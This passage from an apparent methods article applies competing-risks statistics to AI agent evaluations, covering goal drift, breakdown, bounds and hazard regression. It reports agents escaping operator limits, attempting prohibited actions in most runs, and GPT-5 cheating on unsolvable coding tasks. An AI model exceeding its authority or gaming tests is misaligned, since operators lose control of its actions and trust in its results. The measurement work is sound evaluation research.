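These totals equal the areas under the two cumulative incidence curves up to step 100. Breakdown causes 42% of the failures but 48% of the lost steps, because it tends to happen earlier in these runs. A developer who could eliminate only one might find them almost equally worth fixing, even though drift is more common. The gain would be smaller than the steps lost, because some of the runs saved from one failure would later fail in the other way.

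### Hazards that compete at every attempt

Bouke has a competing-risks model for agents that might exceed their authority. Time is the number of attempts, up to a budget of K. At each attempt, a run that is still going can end in one of three ways: approved completion (hazard s), a safe stop (hazard g), or an escape (hazard e), which is an action that has an effect outside the operator's limits. A monitor that can stop the run adds a hazard d. A run still going after attempt K is censored.

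Escape differs from drift because an agent can exceed its authority while pursuing the goal it was given, or abandon that goal without breaking any limit. The same mathematics applies to both, so a study of drift can replace e with the hazard of drift and add a hazard for breakdown.

If the hazards are constant, with total h = s + g + e + d, the sum for cumulative incidence simplifies to

F_escape(K) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K).

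The part in parentheses is the probability that the run has ended by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. With an unlimited budget, the probability of escape is e/h. An agent with an impossible task, for which s is zero, may still never escape if it sometimes stops on its own or a monitor sometimes stops it.

What happens within a finite budget depends on the size of the hazards as well as their ratio. Bouke compares two cases in which completion and escape are equally likely at every attempt and nothing else can end the run. If both hazards are 0.01, the probability of escape within ten attempts is 0.091 (Bouke prints 0.092). If both are 0.10, it is 0.446. Half of all endings are escapes in each case, but after ten attempts 82% of runs are still going in the first case, compared with 11% in the second. A report that escapes are as common as completions therefore needs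 to include the budget or the total hazard.

The formula can also be turned around to find the largest budget that keeps the probability of escape at or below a tolerance ε. It is

ln(1 − ε × h/e) / ln(1 − h),

rounded down. For the ten fund-manager runs, the constant hazard of failure was 0.0125 per step. Four of the seven failures were drifts, so the hazard of drift was 0.0071. To keep drift at or below 10%, an operator would have to stop the agent after 15 steps. With no budget at all, drift would reach 4/7, or 57%, and breakdown would end the other runs first. For step 100, the constant-hazard formula gives 41% drift and 31% breakdown, fairly close to the Aalen-Johansen estimates of 44% and 32%. Bouke stresses that the budget limit holds only if the hazards really are constant and do not change with the budget.

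Bouke also splits the escape hazard into e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of bounds and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), cited by Bouke, found that agents under one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Goal drift depends on what the agent attempts. A fund manager that orders high-emission stocks has left its goal even if the broker rejects the order, so an evaluator who looks only at completed trades will miss some drift or date it too late.

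A desirable competing event can lower the rate of a bad one. In *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) let GPT-5 flag tasks for human review, and its cheating rate on one group of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Part of the drop may have come from runs that ended in a flag before the model cheated. Bouke points out that the option may also have made the model less inclined to cheat, and that the final rates can't separate these explanations. To separate them, an evaluator would have to record flags as an outcome and estimate the hazards of flagging and cheating at each step. Few of the evaluations that Bouke audited would allow this.

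### Right, wrong and unfinished answers

The mathematics study by Jiang and colleagues is also a large competing-risks analysis, with right and wrong answers as the competing events. It covers 278,700 answers, ten from each of ten model configurations on each of 2,787 competition problems. Only 3.4% reached the 4,096-token limit and were censored.

Here are the results for five of the models on the 1,387 problems that the researchers set aside for testing:

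| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Every answer had the same token limit, so none was censored early and these simple shares equal the Aalen-Johansen estimates at 4,096 tokens.

Stronger models mostly fail by running out of tokens, but Gemma4 31B, the most accurate model, hardly ever runs out. Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B are right about equally often but fail in opposite ways. A larger token limit might help Qwen3.5 9B considerably, but it could do almost nothing for Qwen3 14B.

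Gemma4 31B gives a right answer within the limit 9 percentage points more often than Qwen3.5 9B. Leaving out the unfinished answers would hide this difference, because among finished answers Gemma4 31B is right 97.6% of the time and Qwen3.5 9B 97.7%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the constant-hazard assumption by comparing their full model, in which the hazards vary with the number of tokens, with a version in which they are constant for each problem and model. Averaged over all token limits, the constant version's errors were only about 3% larger, but it did badly at short limits. Within 128 tokens, at least one of ten answers was right 0.4% of the time. The full model predicted 1.4% and the constant version 8.0%, even after a correction fitted to other problems. At 1,024 tokens, the full model matched the actual 84%, while the constant version predicted 73%. Formulas like Bouke's could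 be similarly misleading for short runs if agents need some time before they can finish or fail.

Like agent runs, each of these answers has a budget and can end in one of several mutually exclusive ways. But Anthropic notes that agents use tools over many turns and change their environment as they go, so mistakes can build on one another. A model writing a single answer gets no new information along the way, and nobody pressures it to change its goal. A wrong answer is also a failure of ability, not a departure from the goal. The study is therefore good evidence that competing-risks methods work on language-model data, but not evidence about how often agents drift.

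The event time also has a different meaning. In one of the wrong answers to the prime-factor problem described earlier, the model calculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33, so it rejected the correct factor and finished with a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues date the event to the end of the answer, which suits a study of how many tokens an answer takes. A drift time would have to be the point where the agent first went off course.

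The mathematics data have no category for breakdown, so an answer that repeats itself until it reaches the limit counts as unfinished, just like one that is a few lines from a solution. This does not bias the estimates up to the limit, but it makes the unfinished answers look more promising than they are. In agent runs, an overlooked loop distorts the results more directly. If nobody had noticed the loop in run C and the run had continued to step 100, it would have counted as a cut-off. The estimate for drift would hardly change, at 43%, but the share of runs apparently still working toward their goal would rise from 24% to 35%.

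## How often would agents drift if they did not break down?

An agent that breaks down early has little chance to drift, so it can look more faithful to its goal than it is. The agent from the previous section, with hazards per step of 0.01 for drift and 0.03 for breakdown, drifts in 25% of its runs by step 100. A second agent with the same drift hazard but a breakdown hazard of only 0.002 would drift in 58% of its runs by then. Both agents drift an average of once per 100 steps of work, so the first is no better at keeping to its goal. It drifts in fewer runs because it works for an average of only 25 of the first 100 steps, compared with 58 for the second.

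Comparisons between older and newer models can mislead in the same way if the newer model breaks down less. Suppose the older model has the fragile agent's hazards and the newer one has a breakdown hazard of 0.002. The newer model would need a drift hazard of about 0.003, less than a third of the older model's, just to keep the drift rate at 25%. A rise in the drift rate from one generation to the next is therefore weak evidence that models have become less faithful. A fall is stronger evidence of improvement than it seems, because a newer model that is less likely to break down at every step can have fewer runs that drift only if its drift hazard is lower at some steps.

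Medical researchers face the same problem. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) discusses a trial of estrogen for prostate cancer. Of the 125 patients on a high dose, 21% died of prostate cancer, compared with 28% of the 127 on a placebo. But 50% of the estrogen group died of other causes, compared with 43% of the placebo group, so some of the apparent protection may have come from patients dying of something else first. Young and colleagues suggest reporting the effect on both kinds of death. For the same reason, a report on agents should always give the breakdown rate alongside any drift rate.

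### Four questions about the same two agents

The table shows four quantities that an evaluator might report for the two agents at step 100.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Sturdy agent | Fragile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence of drift | How many runs will drift? | 58% | 25% |
| Cause-specific hazard of drift | How likely is a run that is still working to drift at its next step? | 1% | 1% |
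| Drift or breakdown combined | How many runs will fail in any way? | 70% | 98% |
| Drift in a world without breakdown | How many runs would drift if they could not break down? | 63%, if independent | 63%, if independent |

The combined figure for drift and breakdown helps in planning how many runs will need attention, but it can hide opposite changes in the two. In the estrogen trial, 71% of patients died in one group and 70% in the other. Pohar Perme, Estève and Rachet (2016), in *Analysing population-based cancer survival*, found it useful to split overall mortality into the probabilities of dying from cancer and from other causes.

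A forecaster who expects breakdowns to become rare would want to know how often agents would drift if none broke down. Statisticians call this the net risk. Unlike the other three quantities, it describes runs nobody has observed.

### Why the runs cannot show it

We can think of each run as having two numbers: the step at which it would drift if it could not break down, and the step at which it would break down if it could not drift. The record shows only the smaller number and which event it refers to. Run A in the fund manager example crashed at step 10. Without the crash, it might have drifted at step 11, at step 90 or never, and its record would be the same in each case.

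The 63% figure therefore depends on the assumption that, among runs alike in everything the evaluator measured, the step at which a run breaks down is unrelated to the step at which it would have drifted. If that holds, an analyst can use the runs that are still working to represent those that broke down.

No amount of data on drift and breakdown times can test this assumption of independence. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that a model with independent hidden times can exactly reproduce any observed pattern of endings, so a perfect fit is not evidence of independence. In one of the paper's examples, an animal that could die only of the first of two diseases would have a 37% chance of surviving to age 10. An analysis that wrongly assumes independence would put the chance at 14%, even with unlimited data.

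There are good reasons to doubt independence in agents. A hard task could make an agent more likely both to crash and to give up on its goal. A long context could also raise both risks. (This creates dependence only if some runs have longer contexts than others at the same step. If both hazards simply rise with the step number in every run, the hidden times can still be independent.)

The evidence for such shared causes is indirect. Cao and colleagues found that agents' unauthorized actions were concentrated in certain tasks, so the task matters for at least one kind of misbehavior. Arike and colleagues generally saw much less drift after a long stretch of filler text than after real work, so context length alone may not be an important shared cause.

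Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs, 50 on hard tasks and 50 on easy ones. In the first half of the budget, no run drifts, but 40 of the hard runs break down. In the second half, 8 of the 10 remaining hard runs and 10 of the 50 easy runs drift. Treating the breakdowns as independent of drift gives a drift rate of 18/60, or 30%. But if the 40 broken runs would have drifted as often as the other hard runs, 50% of all runs would have drifted without breakdowns.

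The cause-specific hazard also has this problem. Suppose a newer model drifts exactly as often as the older one on each kind of task but never breaks down. In the second half of the budget, 50 of its 100 runs would drift, compared with 18 of the older model's 60. The hazard rises from 30% to 50% only because more of the hard runs are still going. Young and colleagues therefore warn that a difference in hazards is not generally a causal effect. Comparing the models separately on hard and easy tasks would show that they have the same hazard on each.

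Dependence can also work in the opposite direction. An agent that gets stuck in a loop because it follows its instructions too rigidly would have been unlikely to drift. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated how large the error can be in a population of five equally common groups with different death rates. When the groups with higher death rates also left the study faster, a true survival of 40% appeared as 48%. When they left more slowly, it appeared as 32%. About two-thirds of cases left the study early in these examples, and Slud and Rubinstein found noticeable errors only when early departures were this common and strongly related to the death rate.

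### Bounds that need no assumption

Even without independence, the data limit how often agents could drift in a world without breakdown. A. V. Peterson published the limits in 1976. Let G(t) be the probability that a run would drift by step t if it could not break down. Every run that actually drifted by step t counts toward G(t), so G(t) is at least F_drift(t), the cumulative incidence of drift. A run that would have drifted by step t must either have done so or have broken down first, so G(t) cannot exceed the share of runs that have failed in any way. Together,

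F_drift(t) ≤ G(t) ≤ F_drift(t) + F_breakdown(t).

At the lower bound, none of the broken runs would have drifted by step t. At the upper bound, all of them would have. The Aalen-Johansen estimates for the ten runs give these bounds:

| Step | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 80 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
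| 100 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The estimate of 0.59 at step 100 comes from assigning each broken run a chance of drifting later: 59% for run A, 54% for run C and 33% for run G. The figure for run G is especially weak because it is based on only three runs still working at step 80, one of which drifted. The bounds are also estimates. They rely on the assumption that run E's token cap is uninformative, and with only ten runs, a range that also allowed for chance would extend from about 0.1 to 0.96.

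The distance between the bounds is the share of runs that have broken down, so it grows during a run and is largest for fragile agents. At step 100, the bounds are 58% and 70% for the sturdy agent and 25% and 98% for the fragile one. The fragile agent's range includes the sturdy agent's whole range, so the runs cannot determine which agent would drift more often without breakdown.

Assuming a particular shape for the hazard can narrow the range. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, describes a case in which both observed hazards are constant and the hazard of interest would also be constant without the competing event. That hazard must then be at least as high as its observed value and lower than the sum of the two observed hazards. For the fragile agent, the hazard of drift without breakdowns would lie between 0.01 and 0.04 per step, so between 63% and 98% of runs would drift by step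 100. The lowest figure, 63%, applies if drift and breakdown are independent.

### Narrowing the bounds

Slud and Rubinstein let the analyst express the plausible strength of the dependence as a ratio. The ratio is the odds that a broken run would have drifted at a later step, had it continued, divided by the odds for a run still working at that step. A ratio of 1 gives the same answer as independence, and ratios of zero and infinity give Peterson's bounds. If the ratio for the ten runs is between one-half and two, the range at step 100 shrinks from 0.44–0.76 to 0.54–0.66.

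Slud and Rubinstein studied 167 prostate cancer patients who died of heart attacks, strokes or embolisms. They estimated what percentage would have escaped a fatal heart attack for 51 months if the other two causes had not existed. Peterson's bounds were 17% and 43%. Assuming a ratio between one-half and two narrowed them to 26% and 36%, but that assumption cannot be checked from the data.

**Restarting broken runs** lets an evaluator measure some of what would otherwise be guessed. Suppose an evaluator resumes runs A, C and G ten times each from a checkpoint shortly before the breakdown. If five of each ten continuations drift by step 100, three stay on their goal and two break down again, then between 50% and 70% of the broken runs would have drifted. The bounds become 0.44 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.60 and 0.44 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.66.

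Restarting from step 1 would not help, because it only produces another run of the same kind. Bedford and Lindqvist (2004), in *The identifiability problem for repairable systems subject to competing risks*, found something similar for machines with two parts that can affect each other's failure rates. A long enough record reveals how the parts affect each other if only the failed part is replaced each time, because each part then runs alongside the other at many different ages. Replacing the whole machine, or restoring the failed part to its condition just before the failure, was not enough in their model. Evaluating agents is easier, because the resumed runs directly show how often drift follows. But the result applies only to that kind of restart, which might itself prevent some drift, for example by shortening a cluttered context.

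Repairing the software that carries out the agent's actions makes breakdown rarer, which narrows the bounds. It also provides an indirect test of whether drift and breakdown are independent. If they are, and engineers cut the fragile agent's breakdown hazard from 0.03 to 0.002, 58% of its runs should drift by step 100. A much higher figure would suggest that the runs saved from breakdown were unusually prone to drift, or that the repair itself caused drift. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but comparing several different repairs might.

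**Modeling shared causes** means estimating drift separately for runs that differ in some measured way and averaging the results. In the example with hard and easy tasks, 80% of the surviving hard runs and 20% of the easy ones drifted, which gives the correct average of 50%. The method fails if every hard run breaks down, because there are then no surviving hard runs from which to estimate drift. It also fails if the ten surviving hard runs were easier than the rest in some way that nobody recorded. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which explanatory variables make it possible to estimate the hidden times even when they are dependent, but only within two specific families of models.

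### Is a world without breakdown worth estimating?

Statisticians disagree about whether to estimate risks in a world without competing events. Critics object that nobody can say how such a world would come about. According to *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020), such a risk is ill-defined and scientifically uninteresting when preventing the competing event is infeasible, as it usually is with death. Young and colleagues add that prevention may be realistic only for some cases. In a study of hospital infections, doctors could delay the discharge of some patients, but keeping everyone in, including those who had recovered, would be unrealistic. Andersen and Keiding, in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models*, propose three principles, including "stick to this world", for judging whether such quantities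 mean anything in practice.

Cancer registries routinely depart from that principle. *Cancer outcomes research* explains that most published estimates of cancer survival are calculated as if patients could die only of cancer, because differences in other causes of death would otherwise distort comparisons between countries. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* makes the same argument about comparisons over time, and responds to critics by noting that real-world measures do not isolate deaths from cancer.

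The registries' argument applies well to comparisons of older and newer models. The critics' objection is weaker for agents than for patients, because engineers can prevent many crashes. However, "without breakdown" could refer to many different repairs. More memory, a loop detector and a tool that summarizes long contexts might each prevent the same breakdown but lead to different drift rates.

Another criticism, reported in *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* (Del Sole, Lijoi and Prünster, 2026), is that hidden event times imply every type of event would eventually happen to everyone. Models of agent runs can easily avoid this by allowing some runs never to drift.

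Some of the critics prefer an alternative called a separable effect. They imagine splitting a treatment into a component that acts on the event of interest and another that acts on the competing event, then changing only one of them. For an agent, the two components might be a new prompt that halves the drift hazard from 0.01 to 0.005 and new software that cuts the breakdown hazard from 0.03 to 0.002. The share of runs that drift by step 100 would be:

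| | Old software | New software | No breakdown, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 25% | 58% | 63% |
| New prompt | 14% | 36% | 39% |

The full update raises drift from 25% to 36%, even though the new prompt makes the agent more faithful. The prompt alone reduces drift by 11 percentage points with the old software and 22 with the new. If agents did not break down, the prompt would reduce drift by 24 points.

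In a drug trial, nobody has yet taken the modified drugs, so statisticians must infer their effects from data on the original drug. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) points out that this requires adjusting for shared causes of the event of interest and the competing event, even in a perfect randomized trial. An evaluator of agents can instead run all four combinations of prompt and software and compare the results. The new prompt might also lengthen the context and so affect breakdown, in which case its measured effect on drift would include both its direct effect and its effect through breakdown. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the theory to treatment components that affect the shared causes.

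Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2025), in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics*, compared separable effects with effects in a world without competing events across many hypothetical settings. The two could differ substantially when competing events were common, but the difference was negligible when they were rare. They sometimes had opposite signs, though both were close to zero in those cases. In the estrogen trial, the two approaches gave similar estimates for the first two years, but then the estimates for a world without other deaths became more extreme. Those estimates were also less precise, because a few patients were weighted heavily to represent the many who had died. The largest weight on any patient was 14.4, compared with 3.4 for the separable effect.

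Separable effects are the better choice for an update whose parts engineers can install separately. They are much less useful when a newer model replaces an older one, because the same network affects both drift and breakdown, and engineers can't install only part of it. For that comparison, an evaluator can report the cumulative incidences and cause-specific hazards, along with Peterson's bounds on how often agents would drift if they did not break down.

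The bounds are also more useful if they cover only breakdowns that someone could realistically prevent. More memory might have prevented the crash in run A, but keeping the agent coherent throughout run G might require a different model. If run A's crash is the only preventable breakdown, the bounds on drift by step 100 are 44% and 54%, and assuming independence gives the 49% found earlier by censoring run A.

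## How is the effect of a model, prompt or context on the timing of failure estimated?

A survival curve describes one group of runs, and a log-rank test compares two groups. Evaluations often vary the model, prompt and task at once, and drawing a separate curve for each combination soon leaves few runs per curve. Regression instead uses all the runs together to estimate how much each factor, or covariate, raises or lowers the hazard when the others stay the same. A covariate can be fixed for a run, like the choice of model, or change from step to step, like the length of the context.

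### One row per run per step

The simplest hazard regression first turns each run into a table with one row for every step at which it was at risk. Each row holds the covariates at that step and an outcome, which is 1 if the run failed there and 0 otherwise. Run B of the fund manager example drifted at step 20, so it has nineteen rows with outcome 0 and one with outcome 1. Run I reached the budget without failing, so it has 100 rows with outcome 0. The ten runs give 560 rows, seven of which have outcome 1.

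Cut-off runs need no special treatment, because their rows stop at the cutoff. The probability of run B's rows is the product of nineteen factors of (1 − h) and one factor of h, which equals h(20) × S(19), the likelihood contribution given earlier. Ordinary software for yes-or-no outcomes therefore handles the censoring correctly.

The usual choice is logistic regression, which works with the odds of failing, h/(1 − h). For run i at step t,

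log(h_i(t)/(1 − h_i(t))) = α_t + β × x_i(t).

The terms α_t, one for each step, let the hazard follow any pattern over time. The coefficient β measures the effect of the covariate x, and exp(β) is the odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds when x goes up by one.

Suppose an evaluator tests a firm prompt and a vague one with 400 runs each. The hazards here are unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic short:

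| Step | Prompt | Runs at risk | Runs that drift | Hazard | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 1/9 |
| 1 | Vague | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Firm | 360 | 90 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Vague | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 1 |

The vague prompt triples the odds of drift at both steps, so the odds ratio is 3 and β is log 3, or 1.10. The hazard rises by less, to 2.5 times as high at step 1 and twice as high at step 2. After both steps, 62.5% of the runs with the vague prompt have drifted, against 32.5% of those with the firm prompt. When hazards are around 1% per step, the odds ratio and the ratio of the hazards are almost the same.

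Estimating a separate term for every step requires many failures. In the ten runs, 93 of the 100 steps have no failures, so their estimated log-odds would be minus infinity. The analyst can group the steps instead. Blocks of 20 steps have 2 failures in 190 rows, 2 in 150, 1 in 110, 2 in 70 and none in 40, so the last block still has to be merged with the one before it. A smooth curve in t would also work.

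### Runs that can end in more than one way

If a run can drift or break down, each row has three possible outcomes: the run continues, drifts or breaks down. Multinomial logistic regression compares each kind of failure with continuing:

log(h_drift(t)/(1 − h(t))) = α_t + β_drift × x,

log(h_breakdown(t)/(1 − h(t))) = γ_t + β_breakdown × x,

where h(t) is the total hazard. Each covariate now has two coefficients, which is useful because more memory, say, might prevent breakdowns and do nothing about drift. Bouke describes this as a short step from the single-event regressions that researchers have already fitted to agents.

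A prompt can change the share of runs that break down even if its coefficient for breakdown is zero. The fragile agent from before has hazards of 0.01 for drift and 0.03 for breakdown. A prompt that halves its odds of drifting against continuing, and leaves its odds of breaking down against continuing unchanged, lowers the share of runs that drift by step 100 from 25% to 14%. The share that break down rises from 74% to 83%, because some runs that would have drifted now last long enough to break down. To find these shares, the analyst has to put both fitted hazards into the cumulative incidence formula.

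### Cox regression

The most common survival regression in medicine is the one David Cox published in 1972. It models the hazard itself:

h_i(t) = h_0(t) × exp(β × x_i).

Here h_0(t) is the baseline hazard, which can have any shape, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. If two runs differ only in x, the baseline cancels in the ratio of their hazards, so the ratio is the same at every step. This is the proportional hazards assumption. The cancellation also allows β to be estimated without specifying the baseline (*Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction*, 2026).

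The estimate comes from asking, each time a run drifts, why it was that run and not another. Given that one run in the risk set drifts, the probability that it is run i is

exp(β × x_i) / (the sum of exp(β × x_j) over all runs j at risk).

Suppose runs A, B, D, G and I had a vague prompt and the other five a firm one, and let r = exp(β). When run B drifts at step 20, four vague runs and five firm ones are at risk, so the probability that B is the one to drift is r/(4r + 5). The corresponding probabilities are r/(3r + 4) for run D, 1/(2r + 3) for the firm run F and 1/(r + 2) for the firm run H. The product of these four terms is largest when r is about 1.5. The vague prompt appears to raise the hazard of drift by about half, but the 95% interval for r is about 0.2 to 11. Runs that break down leave the risk set, which is correct because the hazard being estimated is cause-specific.

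When the effect of a covariate changes during a run, a single hazard ratio averages over those changes and may not describe any part of the run well. *Meta-analysis and network meta-analysis of time-to-event outcomes with non-proportional hazards* (2026) adds the covariate multiplied by log(t) to the model, so the hazard ratio at time t is exp(β₁ + β₂ log t). With β₁ = log 4 and β₂ = −0.3, a prompt would quadruple the hazard at step 1 and have almost no effect at step 100.

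Another option is to fit a separate model to each stretch of time. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) did this for about 350,000 lines of source code. For lines inside a condition, the hazard ratio was 0.98 in the first 90 days, 1.23 over the rest of the first year, and 1.16 afterwards. Each model includes only the lines that survived to the start of its stretch, so some of the change in the hazard ratio may reflect which lines were left.

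### Accelerated failure time

An accelerated failure time model describes how a covariate stretches or shrinks the time to failure:

log T = μ + β × x + σ × ε,

where ε is random variation and σ its size. The factor exp(β) multiplies the failure time. If it is 1.5 for a new prompt, and a quarter of the runs with the old prompt failed by step 30 and half by step 60, the new figures are step 45 and step 90. This is easier to explain to an operator than a hazard ratio. But Reeder, Lee and Haneuse (2023), in *Characterizing Quantile-varying Covariate Effects under the Accelerated Failure Time Model*, point out that the same factor has to apply to every quantile. A prompt that moved the first figure from 30 to 50 and left the second at 60 would not fit.

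The analyst must also choose a distribution for ε, and one common choice brings back the assumption of the Cox model. If failure times follow a Weibull distribution with scale λ and shape k, the hazard is

h(t) = k × t^(k − 1) × λ^(−k).

In a Weibull model with scale λ and shape k, a covariate that multiplies λ by c multiplies the hazard by c^(−k) at every time t. The model therefore assumes proportional hazards, so switching to it from a Cox model does not help when the hazards are not proportional. Log-normal and log-logistic models let the hazard ratio change over time.

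### The Fine-Gray model

Jason Fine and Robert Gray proposed a regression in 1999 that acts directly on the cumulative incidence. It uses an artificial risk set in which runs that have broken down remain, although they can no longer drift. When run D drifts at step 40, seven runs are really at risk, but the Fine-Gray risk set has nine because it still includes A and C. The resulting "subdistribution hazard" is 1/9 instead of 1/7. With the 1/10 from step 20, it gives

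1 − 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.20,

which is the Aalen-Johansen estimate of drift by step 40.

Cut-offs complicate this because a run that broke down might later have hit a limit. After run E is cut off at step 50, runs A and C each count as 5/6 of a run, so the hazard at step 60 is 1/(5 + 2 × 5/6), or 0.15. The weights are unnecessary when a limit is known in advance. *The Ghosh-Lin and Fine-Gray models* (2026) leaves such administrative limits out of the weighting and removes each case from the risk set at its own limit. This suits agents well because a fixed step budget is known even for a run that crashed at step 10.

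Fine and Gray assume that a covariate multiplies the subdistribution hazard by a constant. *Stepwise Fine and Gray* (2025) calls this hazard uninterpretable, but notes that the sign of the coefficient shows whether the cumulative incidence rises or falls. The coefficient does not show why the incidence changes. For example, the software update that raised the fragile agent's drift from 25% to 58% by preventing breakdowns has a Cox hazard ratio of 1 for drift but a Fine-Gray ratio of about 3. *Penalized Cause-Specific Hazard Regression under Competing Risks* (2026) finds the Fine-Gray model useful for predicting risk and cause-specific hazards more flexible for studying the effects of covariates.

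The same number means different things in these models. Suppose a new prompt has exp(β) = 0.5:

| Model | Meaning of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Logistic | Among runs still going, the odds of failing at each step are half as high |
| Multinomial, for drift | The odds of drifting against continuing are half as high |
| Cox, for drift | The hazard of drift is half as high at every step |
| Accelerated failure time | Runs fail in half the time, so the prompt makes things worse |
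| Fine-Gray, for drift | Fewer runs drift by any given step; 44% would become 25% |

### Eight models and an early reward

The largest hazard regression on agents so far comes from a delayed-reward experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues. At each of 20 steps, the agent can take one marshmallow, which counts as the event and ends the run, or wait for two at the end. The 84,540 runs cover eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, under 64 combinations of conditions. The prompt could give the agent an age and a degree of craving for sweets, show or hide other agents' choices, and require or merely allow the agent to question itself before deciding.

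The headline figure of 17.6% of agents claiming early seems to be an average over the 512 combinations of model and condition, because the rate across all runs is 16.6% (14,025 claims in 84,540 runs).

A logistic regression with a term for each step gave these odds ratios:

| Comparison | Odds ratio for claiming |
|---|---|
| Child persona vs. adult | 8.65 |
| Senior persona vs. adult | 5.60 |
| No age given vs. adult | 0.90 |
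| Likes sweets vs. craves them | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets vs. craves them | 0.26 |
| No attitude given vs. craves them | 0.24 |
| Must question itself vs. may | 1.10 |
| Alone vs. sees other agents | 0.99 |

Only the last is statistically indistinguishable from 1. If agents with an adult persona had a constant hazard of 0.2% per step, about 4% of them would claim within 20 steps. At 8.65 times that hazard, about 29% of agents with a child persona would. Requiring the agent to question itself has a much smaller effect, which is statistically significant mainly because the experiment is so large.

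The regression pools eight models whose hazards differ in shape. Bogdanov and colleagues describe three shapes: nearly flat (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku), high in the first few steps (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1), and high at both the beginning and the end (Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small). The regression has one set of step terms for all eight models, so a model can only shift the whole pattern up or down. Giving each model its own step terms would fix that. The child and craving personas also amplify the early spike in some models, so 8.65 probably averages a larger effect at the start and a smaller one later. Gemini and DeepSeek account for 57% of the claims whose reasons the researchers classified, so the pooled ratios mostly describe those two models.

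The hazard shapes are judgments made from plots. The paper describes Qwen3-235B's hazard as nearly flat in one part and as having an early spike in another. GPT-4o-mini has only 15 classified claims, enough to show that its hazard is low but not to determine its shape.

The reported median of 17 steps cannot be the median for all runs, since 82% never claimed. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as the median among agents that did claim, but that is inconsistent with their restricted mean of 16.47 steps. The steps are numbered 0 to 19, so an agent that always waits lasts 19 intervals, and the average agent lasted 2.53 fewer. If only the 17.6% of agents that claimed lost any time, they lost an average of about 14.4 intervals each, so they claimed after about 4.6 steps on average. With a median of 17, that average would be at least 8.5, even if every claim below the median came at step 0.

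The figure is more likely an average of medians. The paper lists 16.97 for agents that could see the others and 16.99 for agents that could not, and labels both as means across cells. In cells where most agents waited, the median does not exist, and the software may have used the last step in its place. The survival curves are a better guide to when agents claim.

A smaller companion experiment by Manakina and colleagues used only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the same rewards. Its regression uses cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for agents in the same group behaving alike. It includes whether agents could see one another but not what they saw, so it treats an agent that watched three others give in at step 5 the same as one that watched everyone wait. Manakina and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about agents copying each other.

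### Is taking an allowed reward drift?

The prompt in these experiments tells the agent that it can eat its marshmallow at any time and will get two if it waits, but doesn't tell it to collect as many as possible. Over a third of the claims came at the first step, and an agent that claims then has broken no instruction and abandoned no earlier plan.

The personas further weaken the case for calling early claims drift. An agent told that it is a child who craves sweets is arguably following its prompt when it claims early. Agents with a child persona gave craving or impulse as the reason for 54% of their claims, while those with a senior persona weighed costs and benefits in 64% of theirs. Bogdanov and colleagues say that the models produce reasons to match their assigned roles, and that differences between personas may reflect objectives set by the prompt. When they removed the personas,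 nearly all agents waited to the end. The odds ratio of 8.65 may therefore measure how well the models follow a role.

Bogdanov and colleagues present the task as a test of whether an agent keeps to a commitment under pressure. That reading fits late claims better than early ones. An agent that waits 16 times and then takes one marshmallow has changed course when only a few more steps would have earned it two. If the agent were instructed to obtain two marshmallows, taking one would always be a departure from its goal. As it stands, the experiment shows that hazard regression works on tens of thousands of agent runs, but it provides little evidence about how often agents drift.

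### Covariates that change during a run

All the covariates in these two regressions were fixed before the first step. Many possible causes of drift change during a run, such as the length of the context, whether the agent has been reminded of the goal, and the behavior of other agents. These are easy to add to the row-per-step table, as long as each row contains only what had happened by that step.

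Errors arise when an analyst gives the whole run a single value that depends on how long the run lasted. Suppose 1,000 runs have a constant drift hazard of 0.01 per step, and the software sends a reminder of the goal after step 50 that has no effect. About 395 runs drift before the reminder. Of the 605 that receive it, 239 drift by step 100. The drift rate is therefore 40% among reminded runs and 100% among the others, so the reminder appears effective. This is the same immortal time bias that appeared earlier with warm-up phases. It occurs because a run must last 50 steps without drift to count as reminded.

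If the data has one row per step, the reminder covariate is 0 up to step 50 and 1 afterwards. The roughly 39,500 rows without the reminder contain 395 drifts, and the roughly 23,900 rows with it contain 239. The hazard is 0.01 per step in both sets of rows.

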